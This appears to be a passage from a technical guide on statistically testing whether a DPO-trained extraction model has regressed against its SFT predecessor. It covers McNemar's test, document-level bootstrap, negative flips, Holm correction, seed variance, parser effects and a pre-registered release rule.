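When two models process the same documents, the items on which they disagree provide the useful evidence. Suppose the SFT model finds 400 of 500 test items and the DPO model finds 380. The DPO model misses 40 items that the SFT model found and finds 20 that the SFT model missed, so recall falls by 4 percentage points.

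McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 40 to 20 is likely if each disagreement could equally well have gone either way. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, where b and c are the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 19²/60 = 6.02

This corresponds to p = 0.014. A test that ignored the pairing and treated the 80% and 76% as coming from separate sets of items would give p = 0.13, and the team might dismiss a real loss as chance.

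When comparing two models, the number of questions they disagree on matters as much as the size of the difference in their scores. Tanna and Jindal report a 2-point gain for GRPO over SFT on 500 medical questions, with p = 0.41 and a 95% interval from −3 to +7 points. That p-value implies that the models disagreed on roughly 120 to 150 questions. If they had disagreed on only 14, with GRPO right on 12 and SFT right on 2, the same gain would have had a p-value of about 0.01.

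A model may have regressed even when the p-value is high. With 100 items, 8 lost and 4 gained, the net loss is again 4 points, but p is 0.39 and the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 3. The release decision should therefore take into account the largest loss in that interval as well as whether the difference is significant.

When the team applies McNemar's test to the items in the correct list, it tests only for a difference in recall, because a false item has no counterpart in that list. The team needs another method to test for differences in precision and F1.

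### Resampling whole documents

Bootstrap resampling works for any score. From a test set of 300 documents, the software draws 300 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It pools the correct, false and missed items for each model, computes both F1 scores and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

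The draws have to use whole documents because errors within a document tend to be correlated. If a clinician uses an unusual abbreviation for "metformin" four times in one note, a model may miss all four. Treating them as four independent errors makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated test sets of grouped questions to measure this effect. Ignoring the groups made the standard error of a model's score too small by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.1. If the smaller factor also applied to the difference between two models, the p-value of 0.014 in the 500-item example would rise to about 0.08. Pairing may remove some of the effect, since both models often make errors on the same notes.

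Teams can do all of this with the free Python library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). It runs McNemar's test, switches to an exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, resamples by group, and estimates the sample size that a test needs.

Detecting a smaller loss requires a much larger test set. If two models disagree on 12% of items, as in the 500-item example, the test set needs about 590 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point loss, about 2,350 for a 2-point loss and about 9,400 for a 1-point loss. At six items per note, 2,350 items is roughly 390 dental notes, and a standard error 1.4 times as large would double that. Most teams therefore can't confirm a one-point change, which is about what DPO usually produces on extraction tasks.

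Sampling several answers to each input and averaging the scores also makes the comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that, on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to reach significance and by 8 for a paired one. A paired test with averaging needs a difference of only 2 to 4 points. But averaging measures performance under sampling, and the text-to-SQL results showed that DPO can improve performance under one of sampling and greedy decoding while harming it under the other. A team that will use greedy decoding therefore has to test with it.

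### Items the new version newly gets wrong

A net change in accuracy can hide many gains and losses on individual inputs. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of inputs the old model got right. In the 500-item example, it is 40/400, or 10%, although accuracy falls by only 4 points. Researchers also use this rate to measure regressions caused by preference training (*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, 2026).

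In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Llama 3 8B with its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, by having each answer 2,000 exam questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but accuracy improved on 11.0% of the questions and fell on 10.3% by more than measurement error would explain. The newer model improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. Some of these changes may still be due to chance. In a similar comparison of two Qwen models, the number of questions that got worse was no larger than could arise from randomly shuffling the version labels.

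Negative flips are useful to an extraction team because someone can read them. Sorting forty of them into empty answers, wrong labels, unreadable outputs and annotation errors takes perhaps an hour. If most are empty answers, the model may be growing more likely to return nothing, even though its F1 still looks acceptable.

A single flip may not indicate a reliable change. Cacioli compared one greedy answer per question with the ten sampled ones. Of the questions that appeared to change under greedy decoding, 25% had not reliably changed, and greedy decoding missed 42% of the questions that had. A greedy flip is real for that exact text, but if two answers were nearly tied, a slightly different wording could reverse it. Recording the log-probabilities of the correct and the empty answer shows which flips were close.

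### Several comparisons and several seeds

The more comparisons a team makes, the more likely it is that one will show a regression by chance. With 19 entity types and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62% if the tests are independent. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, comparisons among four equally good models showed at least one false difference 19% of the time.

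Holm's method corrects for testing many types at once. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For 19 types, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0026. These stricter thresholds make real losses harder to confirm, so a team that cares most about one type, such as drug allergies, should name it in advance and test it separately.

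Training with different random seeds shows variation that testing more documents cannot. Aggarwal trained the 3-billion-parameter model six times with the same SFT recipe. The score was the percentage of unpredictable questions the model declined minus the percentage of answerable ones it declined, with 100 being perfect. On questions about cryptocurrency prices, the first three runs scored 100, 88 and 96. The next three scored 100, 67 and 62, so the first three had made the recipe look much more stable than it was.

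A rare collapse may not appear even in several training runs, so it is safest to test the exact model that will be released and to repeat the whole test after every retraining, even when the settings haven't changed.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the variation between seeds as the standard deviation of the final scores, after averaging each run's last few checkpoints. Where several runs cost too much, it proposes using the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run. This gives a useful minimum for the noise, because if F1 moves by two points from one checkpoint to the next, a one-point gain means little. But a single run can't show whether another seed would have collapsed. Wang adds that variation between seeds doesn't replace the error from having a limited set of test questions, so a team needs to consider both.

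### When the parser is at fault

An apparent regression can come from the parser, the software that reads the model's output. Aggarwal added a DPO stage to the 3-billion-parameter model and read its answers with two parsers. The strict parser accepted only a line beginning "DECISION:", while the tolerant one also accepted "RESPONSE:" and a few equivalents.

| Unreadable outputs | SFT | SFT + DPO |
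|---|---|---|
| Strict parser | 2.8% | 13.2% |
| Tolerant parser | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The DPO model had mostly switched to an equivalent prefix. If Aggarwal had judged the model on format alone, they would have discarded it, even though it was at least as good as the SFT version on nearly every measure. In extraction, similar harmless changes include a code fence around the JSON, a renamed field, and "null" in place of an empty list.

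Even a tolerant parser cannot read every output. On another of Aggarwal's tests, with 48 answerable questions about the future, the SFT model answered 95.8% and the DPO model 79.2%. The rest of the DPO model's outputs were unreadable because of a real fault in their format.

A parser can also be too tolerant. Aggarwal's parser required an explicit label and did not guess a decision from loose prose. An extraction parser should likewise never convert an output it cannot parse into an empty list, because a broken answer would then count as correct on every text with nothing to find. In Aggarwal's main experiment, 75% of the outputs from one of the 12 large models were unreadable. That model had seemed cautious because it never committed to a prediction.

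A team can guard against both errors by choosing a strict parser and a tolerant one before the test and applying both, unchanged, to every model. The team counts unreadable outputs as failures instead of excluding them. If the two parsers disagree, someone reads 20 of the disputed outputs. The strict result still matters if the clinic's own software is equally strict, but a small change to that software may then solve the problem without another training run.

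### A release rule

The team should write down its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to adjust them. The numbers below are illustrative. No study has tested them, and they should change depending on how serious a missed or false item would be.

1. **Quick check.** On 50 texts with a marked item, the DPO model finds at least three-quarters as many items as the SFT model.
2. **Counts.** It returns between 60% and 140% of the items per document that annotators found, and no more than 1% of its outputs are unreadable to the software that will use them.
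3. **F1.** On held-out documents at their natural frequency, its F1 is higher than that of both the SFT model and the original. The 95% interval from resampling documents rules out a loss of more than 1 point against either.
4. **Recall.** Overall recall is no more than 5 points below the SFT model's. For any type named in advance as critical, the limit is 2 points.
5. **Stages.** No stage, tested alone, finds less than 95% of what it found with the SFT model.
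6. **Seeds.** Two further runs with other seeds pass the quick check and the counts.

If the model fails any of these, the team releases the SFT model, as long as it beats the original. If it doesn't, the original stays in service.

The choice of recall limit strongly affects which models pass. A 5-point limit would have rejected all four dental models that gained F1 from DPO, because each lost more than 5 points of recall. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid false entries could reasonably set the limit at 15 points, which would still have rejected the collapsed model, since it lost 63.

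Keeping both models in service is a possible compromise, but there is little evidence for it. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of inputs at greatest risk of a negative flip back to the old model. This helps only if the old model corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They also chose the warning signal for each case after seeing the results.

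Even after a successful release, the team should keep the SFT model, its prompts and its parser ready to use. The software can track items per document and the share of empty answers every day without labels, and alert someone if either changes sharply. A change in the mix of incoming documents can also trigger an alert, so the team should first run the SFT model on the same documents. If its figures have changed just as much, the documents are probably the cause. If only the DPO model's figures have changed, the team can switch back to the SFT model while it investigates.
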